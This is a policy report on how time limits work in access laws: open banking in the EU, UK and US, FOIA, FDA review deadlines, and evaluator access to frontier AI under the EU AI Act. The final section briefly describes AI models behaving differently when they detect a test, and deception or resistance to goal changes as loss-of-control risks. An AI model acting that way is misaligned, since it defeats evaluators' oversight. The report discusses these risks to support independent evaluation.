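The EU's revised Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, opened payment accounts to other firms in 2018. A firm first needs authorisation or registration from a national regulator, but after that it doesn't have to apply to anyone for each connection. When a customer signs up for a budgeting app, for example, the app's operator identifies itself to the bank as an authorised firm, the customer confirms the request by logging in with the bank, and the bank sends the balance and recent transactions, all within moments.

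A separate technical regulation sets out what the bank must provide. British law has kept a copy of it, with the main duties in the chapter *Common and secure open standards of communication*. According to an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the bank can either build a dedicated interface (an API for outside firms) or let those firms connect through the online banking service that its customers use.

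#### A standard that runs every day

A bank that builds a dedicated interface for outside firms must keep it as available and as fast as its customers' online banking, and must offer the same level of support. Its performance targets for the interface must be at least as strict as those for online banking. Every quarter, the bank publishes statistics on both, so anyone can check whether outside firms are getting worse treatment.

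The rule ties the outsiders' connection to a service that the bank already has a commercial reason to maintain. If the bank's own app failed every evening, customers would complain and some would leave. The regulator doesn't have to work out what level of service is technically possible, because the bank already provides it to its own customers every day.

Under this approach, a bank with bad online banking may offer outsiders something equally bad. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE, 2026), which writes the UK's common standards, warns that matching a poor customer-facing service could produce poor results for everyone, so it also gives banks indicators of availability and performance. In *Change and communication management*, OBIE asks banks to announce planned downtime at least five business days ahead, and a month ahead where practical, so that firms can plan around it.

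National authorities in the EU must monitor the interfaces and stress-test them. The regulation leaves many of the details open, and the EBA has received a question about what the monitoring should cover and how authorities should run the tests.

#### The fallback when an interface fails

Firms may presume that a bank's interface is down when five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds. This is about as close as EU payments law comes to a time limit for access. The bank and the firm must then report the problem to their national authorities without delay, according to *Common and secure open standards of communication*. The firm may connect through the customers' online banking until the bank restores the dedicated interface to the required level.

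The fallback is useful because it doesn't depend on a regulator finding time to act. It also removes much of what a bank might gain by neglecting its interface, since others can still get the data through a route the bank controls less.

A bank can obtain an exemption from providing the fallback if its interface has proved reliable. The regulator must withdraw the exemption if the interface falls short for more than two consecutive weeks, and the bank then has at most two months to build the fallback. A reliable interface therefore saves the bank money, a more immediate incentive than a fine at the end of an investigation.

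The DSA sets no comparable standard for public platform data. If a platform's research API returns half the posts for three weeks during an election campaign, researchers have no published target to measure it against, and scraping is a less dependable fallback.

The EU is replacing its payments rules. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, national ambassadors confirmed it on 22 April 2026, and Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May (Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026)). Most of the new rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected them to start applying in the first half of 2028.

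### The United Kingdom's order to nine banks

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in August 2016 that the older and larger banks did not compete hard enough for customers, and part of its remedy was to make them share data. According to the preamble to the CMA's *Directions for Santander 2017* (2017), an order of 2 February 2017 required the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to adopt a common API standard. They had to release the data for personal and business current accounts by 13 January 2018, a little over 11 months after the order.

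The nine were Barclays, Lloyds, HSBC, RBS, Santander, Nationwide, Danske, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank (AIB). The order also gave them two weeks, until 16 February 2017, to set up the body that would write and maintain the standards, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. This body became OBIE. The banks paid for it, but the CMA determined its governance, composition and budget, so the banks could not cut the staff who checked on them. The order also required the appointment of a trustee, who led the work to an agreed timetable.

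#### Who met the January 2018 deadline

Three of the nine banks released all the data on time. The other six told the CMA in advance that they could not. On 19 December 2017, 25 days before the deadline, the CMA gave each of the six a direction that set a new timetable for the missing data and required progress reports. The CMA's running record of the case, *Retail banking market investigation*, shows when the CMA lifted each direction. Some press reports counted five banks instead of six because they left out Nationwide.

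| Bank | Direction lifted | Time after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RBS | 27 February 2018 | 6 weeks |
| Nationwide | 6 March 2018 | 7 weeks |
| HSBC | 13 June 2018 | 5 months |
| Barclays | 20 July 2018 | 6 months |
| Bank of Ireland | 12 December 2018 | 11 months |
| Santander (for its subsidiary Cater Allen) | 29 September 2021 | 44 months |

The CMA lifted a direction only after it or the trustee was satisfied that the bank complied, so the data may have been available somewhat earlier. Even so, several delays seem to have lasted longer than first estimated. City AM's *Five UK banks given Open Banking deadline extension by CMA* reported that Barclays, RBS and HSBC would get a few extra weeks, Bank of Ireland several months and Cater Allen a year, but only RBS and Bank of Ireland came close to these periods.

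The longest delay was at Cater Allen, Santander's private banking arm, so it did not affect most of Santander's customers. The CMA changed Cater Allen's timetable twice and granted it an exception to the order in March 2025.

The deadline was also less definite for the public than it sounded. Riddy's *Six of the nine biggest banks have missed the government's Open Banking* (2018) explained that the banks that were ready began with a period of controlled testing, and that customers were due to get the service in March. The CMA's *Retail banking remedies* (2018) later described a gradual launch from January to June.

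Only a third of the banks met the deadline, which is a poor result. But within 11 months the directions had ended for all but one of the late banks, and the remaining one concerned a single small subsidiary. The deadline gave the CMA a date against which to measure each bank's delay and a reason to demand a new date from each.

#### Missing the next deadline

The banks had to add features in a series of releases. One feature, app-to-app redirection, lets customers using a budgeting or payment app approve a request in their bank's own phone app. Without it, customers have to go through a web browser, and some give up before finishing.

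In December 2018, Bank of Ireland, Danske and HSBC admitted they would be up to six months late with this feature for payments. The trustee issued directions to all three at once, calling the delay a failure to comply with the order and warning that it would probably slow adoption of open banking (OBIE's *Trustee Directions issued to Bank of Ireland, Danske Bank and HSBCG* (2018)).

On 1 April 2019 the CMA then issued directions to Santander, Lloyds and the same three banks as before. Lloyds and Danske had both been on time in 2018. Banks that expected to be several months late now had to hire outside professionals to test their plans and monitor their progress. This costs a bank more than writing another progress report, and it gives the regulator a second opinion on whether the delay is due to technical problems or the bank's priorities.

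Lloyds satisfied the CMA in August 2019, Danske in October and Santander in November. HSBC took until August 2020. The CMA didn't lift Bank of Ireland's direction until 29 June 2023, more than four years after issuing it.

In its *Roadmap Completion Decision* (January 2023), the CMA accepted that the six largest providers had implemented everything on the timetable, five years after the first deadline. The CMA had revised that timetable several times, partly because of Covid, so the banks were working to later deadlines than the original ones. The CMA said in its press release that millions of customers were benefiting, which is a sign of real use but doesn't show how often the connections fail.

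The smaller banks took longer. AIB and Bank of Ireland had until July 2022 to finish a feature that lets an outside firm move money automatically between a customer's own accounts. Neither had finished it by June 2023, so the CMA wrote to them that month. By then, the CMA was relying partly on the banks' voluntary promises to report more often.

#### What moved the banks

The banks probably weren't acting out of fear of a fine, because at the time the CMA could not fine a bank for breaching an order of this kind and would have had to ask a court to enforce it. The CMA's record of the case consists largely of directions, revised dates and letters.

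The common standard helped a lot because it let a start-up build one connection instead of nine, and let OBIE's staff test each bank against the same list. Without it, each bank could have argued about whether its own version counted as delivery. Under the DSA, by contrast, each platform writes its own data catalogue.

OBIE also had staff whose job was to follow up on delays. OBIE's *CMA9 Implementation Plan* (2019) publicly listed when each bank would deliver each feature and marked the deadlines banks had missed, so a bank's board, its rivals and journalists could all see them. The trustee could act on a forecast of delay, as in December 2018, before the deadline passed.

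The recipients had money at stake as well. A payment firm whose customers can't connect to HSBC loses sales the same day, so it has a strong reason to keep reporting the fault. A doctoral student with a broken data feed is more likely to change topic. This explanation is plausible, but the British evidence for it is less direct than for the other two. In 2017 and 2018, the banks told the authorities that they would be late, so the first directions did not depend on complaints. Commercial users probably matter more once the connection exists, because they notice a failure within minutes, whereas a regulator might learn of it from the next quarter's statistics.

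All these measures applied to the same nine banks at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They also worked better at some banks than at others. Bank of Ireland had the same standard, trustee and public chart as RBS but took years longer to introduce some features. Size may explain part of this, since a smaller bank has to spread the cost of new systems over fewer customers.

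### The United States: a date that courts and regulators moved

The CMA moved deadlines for one bank at a time and left the other banks' deadlines unchanged, while in the United States the date moved for the whole industry.

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the detailed rule until October 2024. The largest institutions were to comply by 1 April 2026, and smaller ones at yearly intervals until 2030. The rule generally prohibited banks from charging other firms for the data. It also required a bank's interface to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month. A fixed number prevents a bank from meeting the standard by merely matching its own bad service, but a regulator has to choose the number and defend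 it.

A bank and two banking associations sued over the CFPB's rule. While the case was pending, the agency, by then under the Trump administration, came to oppose its own rule. Its notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), published that August, reopened four issues, including who may request data on a consumer's behalf and whether banks may charge fees. The agency also planned to propose later compliance dates, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for bankers.

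By October 2025, the first compliance date had moved to 30 June 2026. Judge Danny Reeves, of a federal court in Kentucky, then barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. He thought the agency was unlikely to issue a new rule before that date and could not tell whether it would extend the deadline (American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*). He also found that the banks would probably succeed on several claims, including that the CFPB had exceeded its powers (National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB’s Open Banking Rule* (2025)).

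The original date of 1 April 2026 therefore passed without any bank having to comply. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) called the result "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". Banks that had built their interfaces early had paid for something they did not yet need, while those that had spent nothing on preparing had avoided that expense. Other companies facing a new access law may therefore delay their own preparations.

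The replacement has also been slow. The CFPB reportedly considered issuing a new rule in late 2025 without first asking for public comments, but later reports suggested that it would follow the full procedure (Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*). In early August 2026, it sent a proposal to the White House for review without making the text public. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) explains that this review ordinarily takes up to 90 days and that the public can comment only after it ends.

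Fees may matter more than the new date. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB was considering whether to let banks charge after answering a certain number of requests for free. A lender that checks an applicant's account once might never pay, but a budgeting app that updates several times a day could quickly use up its free requests. A high enough price would then restrict the app's access even if every bank had met its deadline.

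Banks can fairly object that a secure interface is expensive to build and run, and that the firms that profit from it are often their competitors. It is hard to set an access fee that covers a bank's costs without letting the bank price rivals out of the market.

### The EU's financial data proposal: a date that hasn't started

PSD2 covers payment accounts only. In June 2023, the European Commission proposed a regulation on financial data access, known as FiDA, to extend sharing to savings, loans, investments, insurance and some pensions. Firms would join data-sharing schemes, where they would agree on technical standards and how much the recipient pays.

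All FiDA's deadlines run from the day the regulation enters into force. The Commission wanted the schemes ready after 18 months and data flowing after 24. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both wanted to give the industry more time (Linklaters' *Design of EU open finance rules set to move to next stage*). In December 2024, the Council proposed three stages:

| Data (main categories) | Schemes ready | Data sharing begins |
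|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit, accounts, savings, motor insurance | 18 months | 24 months |
| Mortgages, investments, crypto-assets | 30 months | 36 months |
| Other loans, other insurance, data on firms' creditworthiness | 42 months | 48 months |

Linklaters expected lawmakers to agree on a final text of the proposal by summer 2025. But a leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 work programme suggested withdrawing it, and the Commission decided to keep it only at the last minute, after the department responsible for it objected, according to Freshfields' *Risen from the ashes*. Negotiators met for a second time in June 2025, and nothing further happened in Parliament over roughly the next nine months.

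Some member states wanted the schemes to build interfaces only for data for which firms had already shown demand. This would save banks from building interfaces that nobody uses. The European Commission's *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), a discussion paper that is not an official position, rejects the idea because it would let companies decide when the law applies to them. Some data might then never become available in some countries. It's also hard to prove demand for a service that no one can yet offer.

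The paper suggests a compromise in which the Commission reviews each stage before starting the next. It would check whether the interfaces work and whether firms are using them and paying. If a scheme's terms have failed, the Commission could impose its own. This is a sensible way to learn from experience and to catch interfaces that exist but don't work. But after the first stage, the Commission would have to adopt a new regulation before firms gained direct access to each further group of data, and month 36 or 48 would become the earliest it could do so. Banks that wanted more time would have an obvious moment to lobby for it, and they could cite a disappointing first stage, perhaps caused by their own poor interfaces, as a reason to postpone the second.

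None of these periods has begun. The Council of the European Union's *State of play of legislative proposals in the field of financial services* (3 July 2026) lists no step on FiDA since the Council settled its negotiating position in December 2024. If the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2028 on the terms in the discussion paper, a mortgage broker could not demand a customer's records directly from another lender before January 2031, and even then the law would not guarantee access by any particular date.

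## When a time limit changes behaviour

Most of the access laws described so far are too new to show how people respond to a time limit over decades. Freedom of information laws, which give anyone the right to request government records, are much older, and American drug reviewers have worked to target dates since the early 1990s. In both cases the limit applies to a public authority, so the evidence is a better guide to how a Digital Services Coordinator might behave than to how a platform would.

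### Twenty working days for public records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) dates from 1966. Congress added a ten-day limit in 1974 and doubled it to 20 days in 1996, according to GAO's *Freedom of Information Act* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office. An agency now has 20 working days to decide what to release and what to withhold, and it can take ten more in unusual circumstances, for instance if it has to search a field office or review a very large number of records. It must then hand over the documents "promptly", so FOIA has the same gap between decision and delivery as the DSA.

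At the end of September 2025, agencies had 339,671 requests that were past this limit, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That was 27% more than a year earlier and over three times the 2015 figure. In the year to September 2025, agencies received 1.7 million requests and finished about 72,000 fewer, which explains nearly all of the increase.

The summary gives no on-time rate for all requests. Agencies finished 23% of complex requests (those involving many records or several offices) within 20 days, down from 27% the year before. GAO put the same share at 38% in 2013 and 14% in 2022.

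A requester whose agency misses the limit can sue at once, without first appealing to the agency. The judge may allow more time if the agency shows exceptional circumstances and has worked diligently. A late agency also loses the right to charge certain fees, but this gives it little incentive to meet the limit. Fees go to the Treasury, and agencies collected only $2.5 million in the 2025 fiscal year, against costs of $661 million.

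#### Staff and workload

At 25 large US agencies, full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% in 2025 and the backlog rose by 27%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the office that mediates between requesters and agencies.

The figures for individual agencies fit this explanation only loosely. The Department of Education lost more than half its FOIA staff, and its backlog rose by 84%. The Small Business Administration added staff and cut its backlog by 73%. But the Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog did not grow, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the same number of staff and its backlog rose by almost half. Across the government, agencies finished about 27% more requests per staff member than the year before. They still fell behind because new requests rose by 14% while staff numbers fell.

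Staff cuts can also weaken the main remedy. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Trump Cuts Slow Access To Public Records?* cites 26 cases in which government lawyers revealed staff shortages when they asked for more time. If judges accept staff shortages as a reason for delay, a government can extend its own deadline by cutting staff in the office that has to meet it.

#### Britain and New Zealand

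Britain also allows 20 working days, and its central government reports much better results. In January to March 2026, the bodies it monitors answered 89% of requests in time, up from 76% a year earlier, according to the official bulletin *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). A requester who hears nothing can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order an answer, and a court can treat disobeying that order as contempt.

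| | United States | United Kingdom, central government |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to March 2026 |
| Requests received | 1,707,197 | 20,592 |
| Answered in time | 23% of complex requests within 20 days; no overall rate in the official summary | 89%, including permitted extensions |
| Still waiting | 339,671 past the limit | 1,602 from that quarter not yet processed |
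| Main remedy | Lawsuit | Complaint to the Information Commissioner |

New Zealand, which also has a limit of 20 working days, does even better. Its Public Service Commission (2026) reports that 101 agencies answered 98.4% of requests on time in the first half of 2026. None of the three countries automatically fines officials for missing the limit, so fines can't explain the difference between them.

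Performance can also change quickly under the same law. Bristol's city council answered 71% of requests on time in April to June 2025 (Bristol City Council's *Freedom of information compliance statistics 2025 to 2026*) and 91% a year later (Bristol City Council's *Freedom of information compliance statistics 2026 to 2027*). The council faced public criticism over its backlog in between, which may have helped, but its figures don't show why the rate rose.

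### What counts as on time

The British rate counts answers that took longer than 20 working days as on time if the law permitted the extension. Officials can take extra time to weigh the public interest in releasing a document, and The National Archives gets ten more working days for archival records. An answer that took two months may therefore count as on time.

The headline rate can also improve while most of the government gets slower. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the main ministries' rate fell from 91% to 88%, while the rate for the other monitored bodies rose from 61% to 91%. That rise was largely due to The National Archives, which had lowered the national rate while it struggled with requests for millions of old military service records. In early 2026 it received 2,555 fewer requests than in the same quarter of 2025, and its recovery raised the national rate again.

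Pauses have a similar effect. In the United States, the time limit starts running only when a request reasonably describes the records and follows the agency's published rules. The agency can then pause it once to ask the requester for information. The days before the start and during the pause don't count towards the limit.

Staff shortages may not lower an on-time rate either, at least for a while. Answering a request that is already late can't raise the rate, so a manager who cares about it has reason to deal with new and easy requests first, while the old ones get older. American figures on requests for priority treatment show that a high rate can hide long delays. Agencies decided 91% of these requests within the ten days allowed, yet the average was 25 days. If that average covers all the requests, the late ones must have taken more than six months on average.

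On-time rates also don't show what requesters received. Of the 20,592 British requests, officials had granted 5,380 in full, or about a quarter. In the United States, almost half the requests that agencies finished ended for procedural or administrative reasons, most often because the agency found no records. Many of those closures are proper, since an agency can't release a document that doesn't exist, but the on-time rate doesn't distinguish them from successful requests.

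GAO found that many US agencies had reported inaccurate average processing times. Its later audit, *Freedom of Information Act* (2026), found that two sets of figures for the Army National Guard's requests disagreed, and the responsible officials couldn't explain why.

### Target dates for new drugs

In the early 1990s, drug companies complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took years to review new medicines. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying a fee with each application. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions, and it used the money to hire reviewers. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, which gives the agency a reason to meet those dates even though it faces no penalty for a single late decision.

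By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and that no law compelled the agency to meet these deadlines.

The average can be 19 months when the target is ten because the target is for a decision, which need not be an approval. The FDA can meet it by telling the company what is still missing, and a new period starts when the company applies again.

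The drug-review fees and deadlines were introduced together, so the fall in review times doesn't show how much the deadlines contributed alone. FOIA offers a rough comparison, because Congress gave agencies a deadline but no funding that grows with the number of requests. Reviewing a drug is very different from searching for emails, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a deadline would do much to speed up an authority that can't hire more staff.

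#### Approvals just before the deadline

The target dates may also have made some decisions worse. Harvard government professor Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and checked which ones later had problems. Carpenter found that many approvals came "right up against the deadline" (Harvard News Office, 2008).

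The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. In the original version, the odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute approvals. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The odds that the maker would later drop at least one form of the drug, such as a particular dose, were 3.3 times as high.

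These estimates were very imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a very large one.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong, and that they found no statistically significant link when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but defended their conclusion. The original ratios are therefore not a reliable measure of the effect's size. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems.

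Even a solid correlation would have two possible explanations. Reviewers might have rushed, or the drugs still under review near the deadline might already have been the doubtful ones, or both. It is much easier to show that decisions bunched near the deadline than that the deadline caused harm.

For research access, bunching would mean that many decisions arrive just before the deadline. Ireland rejected the TikTok application on about the 78th of 80 working days, though one case can't establish a pattern. A rushed approval would worry the patients or users whose data the researchers receive, and a rushed refusal would harm the researchers.

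### Work that has no deadline

Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell argued in their 2008 article *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that a deadline can speed up the act it covers. It can also draw staff away from other work and lower the quality of a decision if officials have to cut short their inquiries.

FOIA lawsuits shift an agency's effort toward the requesters who sue. A lawsuit gets a judge's attention, and the agency has to assign staff to the case. GAO found that agencies regularly told the Department of Justice that the demands of litigation had added to their backlogs. Requesters who didn't sue wait longer as a result. This is a real drawback, but abolishing lawsuits would remove the one consequence that an agency can't ignore.

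A small regulator would face the same choice under an access law. Suppose it has four staff and must decide new applications within 80 working days, but has no deadline for handling complaints about platforms that deliver poor data. The manager could sensibly put all four on applications whenever the queue grows. Researchers might then get approved faster but receive worse data.

### When delay pays

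A company differs from a public authority in that it can profit from delay and a regulator can fine it. Its choice can be written as a simple comparison. Delay of T days pays if

gT > q(F + f(T − L)), for T greater than L.

Here g is the company's gain from each day of delay, and q is the chance that the regulator enforces the rule. F is the lump fine, f is the daily penalty, and L is the number of days before the daily penalty starts. Up to day L, the comparison is therefore only between gT and qF.

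A hypothetical firm has annual turnover of €36.5 billion. It values each day of delay at €200,000, because its engineers can work on other things and researchers can't publish embarrassing findings. The daily penalty is €5 million, the DSA's maximum for such a firm on the narrower reading. The lump-sum fine is €40 million, the same amount X had to pay for obstructing researchers.

With prompt enforcement, the chance of enforcement is 90% and the daily penalty starts after 30 days. With slow enforcement, the chance is 30% and the daily penalty starts after 720 days, which is about how long the Commission took to fine X.

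| Length of delay | Gain (€ million) | Expected cost, prompt (€ million) | Expected cost, slow (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| 180 days | 36 | 711 | 12 |
| 720 days | 144 | 3,141 | 12 |
| 900 days | 180 | 3,951 | 282 |

If enforcement is prompt, delay is unprofitable at any length. A 180-day delay, for example, has an expected cost of 0.9 × (40 + 5 × 150), or €711 million, against a gain of €36 million.

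Under slow enforcement, delay becomes profitable after 60 days and stays profitable until about day 821. The firm gains most, €132 million, by giving access on day 720, just before the daily penalty starts. After that, each further day brings in €0.2 million and costs an expected €1.5 million. A higher daily penalty would not change this plan, because the firm gives access before the penalty starts.

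In this example, the date when the daily penalty starts matters more than the chance of enforcement. If that chance rose to 90% but the penalty still started after 720 days, the firm would gain €108 million by waiting until then. If the chance stayed at 30% but the penalty started after 30 days, the firm would never profit from delay.

A larger lump-sum fine could also deter delay. If the chance of being fined is 30%, a fine above €480 million would make the expected penalty greater than the gain from a 720-day delay. That is about 1.3% of this firm's turnover, well within the DSA's limit of 6%. A regulator might well fine a firm this large more than it fined X, but this deters delay only if the firm expects it when deciding whether to wait.

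The least reliable number is g. Only the company could estimate it, and it wouldn't be constant. Hiding a finding may be worth far more in the week before an election than in August, while building a data export costs about the same now or next year. The chance of enforcement would probably rise as a delay became more notorious. A company may also resist on principle, or give way because its staff or advertisers are unhappy.

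The formula also fails as a general account of behaviour. It predicts that without fines, anyone who gains from delay will delay forever. But New Zealand's officials mostly answer on time without fines, and Britain's banks opened their data although the CMA couldn't fine them. The formula is more useful for checking a proposed penalty. If companies would still clearly gain from delay, the law has to rely on something else to make them comply.

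### Meeting the limit without giving access

Faster enforcement gives a company a reason to meet the time limit. Researchers still may not get what they need, because the company can stop the time limit from running in several ways.

The simplest way to meet a deadline is to refuse early, which takes an authority much less work than approving a request. British officials refused 2,196 requests in January to March 2026, more than a tenth of all those received, because answering would have cost more than the legal limit. Many of these refusals were probably justified, since some requests are enormous. But they count as answers, and a requester who narrows the question and tries again starts a new period. A company that judges applications itself, as platforms do for public data, can use refusal in the same way.

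A company that can't refuse a request can still deliver data of little use. It might remove the columns researchers need, replace individual records with weekly averages, or supply a file with no explanation of the codes. Incomplete answers can become common, as they have with public records requests. American agencies released everything in 16% of the requests they finished in 2023 and in 12% in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. In 2025 the share was below 10%.

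In 2025, three-quarters of US agencies' decisions on the records themselves were partial releases. That doesn't prove obstruction, because about 60% of the exemptions agencies cited protect personal privacy, and a document may be just as useful with a stranger's name blacked out. Both that document and one with whole pages blacked out are counted as partial releases in the statistics.

Calling an application incomplete can keep the time limit from starting to run, or end the case before anyone decides it. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) collected 26 letters from 2024 and 2025 in which US agencies asked it to clarify or narrow a request. In 18 of them, the agency threatened to close the case if the answer came late. The Archive, a research institute that files many requests, counted only its own cases, so its audit can't show how common the practice is.

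One of these requests was for reports on the US military's greenhouse gas emissions. The Department of Energy found 92,823 pages that might be relevant and gave the Archive three business days to narrow the request, saying it would treat silence as a voluntary withdrawal. The department had good reason to ask for a narrower request, because nobody could review that many pages in 20 working days. But three days is very little time to rewrite a request without knowing what is in the pages.

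In August 2025 the same department moved to drop overdue requests filed before 1 October 2024 unless the requesters emailed to say they were still interested (Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025)). A requester who had changed jobs or missed the notice would lose their place in the queue, and the backlog would shrink without the department releasing any records.

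## What current law gives outside evaluators of frontier AI

No current law gives independent researchers a general right to test a frontier model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand almost any kind of access for itself. Most developers have promised access to some evaluators, whom the developers choose. From January 2027, researchers will have one legal claim under the DSA, to data from ChatGPT but probably not to the model behind it.

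Four researchers at the University of Bologna might suspect that a new model behaves more carefully when it detects a test. They would want to run the model thousands of times and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They would also want to see the developer's own results and repeat the tests on a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

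### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the office gained enforcement powers a year later.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission sets a deadline in each request. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information provided isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

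*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission may ask for access to an API, source code, the model's weights or the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, and to have all the access that the developer's employees have. This would suit the Bologna question well, since an evaluator could compare what the model writes with what happens inside it.

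The Commission's order must state a time limit. It may also set minimum connection speeds, so that a developer can't comply by opening an interface too slow to use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, because a developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The regulation doesn't fix the length of the time limit, which could be a week or three months. A developer can ask for more time, but must give reasons and ask before the limit expires. The Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. A document that doesn't open counts as not received, so sending one doesn't meet the deadline.

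#### Fines and pressure on the product

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined if it intentionally or negligently fails to give access, ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a firm with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is about €1.1 billion, half of what the DSA allows.

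The Act doesn't clearly provide for a daily penalty. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting an amount, but it gives the Commission power to impose only fines. The length of a delay still matters because the Commission must consider how long the breach lasted. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Neither Article 101 nor the regulation sets a deadline for the Commission's decision after that.

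The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may worry the developer more than a fine. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if it sees signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Late access alone would probably not justify that. But a developer that withholds access to a model that already looks dangerous could lose far more in sales than it would pay in fines.

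According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office's first choice for now remains "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it may use its formal powers when these dialogues fall short. Dialogue can be quicker than a formal order if the developer cooperates, but outsiders can't tell what the office asked for or how long the developer took to answer.

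#### Working for the AI Office as an expert

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally selects them through an open call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Bologna researchers could respond to a call if they had suitable security arrangements.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission would look at any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably necessary because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned it by working with the companies that make them. The developer can object if it believes an expert lacks independence or the required expertise.

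The researchers would get excellent access, but they would be working on the Commission's question and bound by confidentiality. To have their own suspicion investigated, they would have to persuade either the scientific panel to send an alert or a company that builds products on the model to lodge a formal complaint.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes how to do so. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta declined in July 2025. Companies use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof.

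Loss of control is one of four risks that the safety chapter requires every signatory to assess. The chapter lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes, so alignment evaluation falls within the Code.

#### Before release

A signatory must fully assess a model before placing it on the EU market. As part of this assessment, qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions.

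A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with acceptable risks. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, for instance in capabilities or tendencies, that could materially increase the risk.

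The word "known" makes this exception less reliable for alignment. Two models can have the same scores but behave differently when they detect a test, and the developer might discover this only through the evaluation it is allowed to skip. The developer makes the judgement itself but has to justify it to the AI Office. The exception should matter more for cheaper versions and small updates than for a new flagship model, which usually scores higher than its predecessor. If the earlier model proves not safe enough to serve as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and by then it may have replaced the newer model as well.

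The other exception applies when a developer has looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Evaluators who are admitted should receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes chains of thought, the model's internal activations, relevant training data and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In many cases, this would give the Bologna team nearly everything it needs.

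The Code also gives an example of adequate evaluation time: at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The example doesn't bind the developer. Unlike an access deadline, it protects the evaluators' working time and doesn't limit how long the developer may take to open access. The four weeks seem to include designing, debugging and analysing the tests, so a developer could argue that one week with the model was enough if the evaluators had spent the other three preparing.

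A developer that runs a 20-day call for applicants and then allows 20 days of testing needs at least eight weeks before release, plus time to choose among the applicants. A developer that starts later has to delay the release, shorten the testing or rely on an exception.

#### After release

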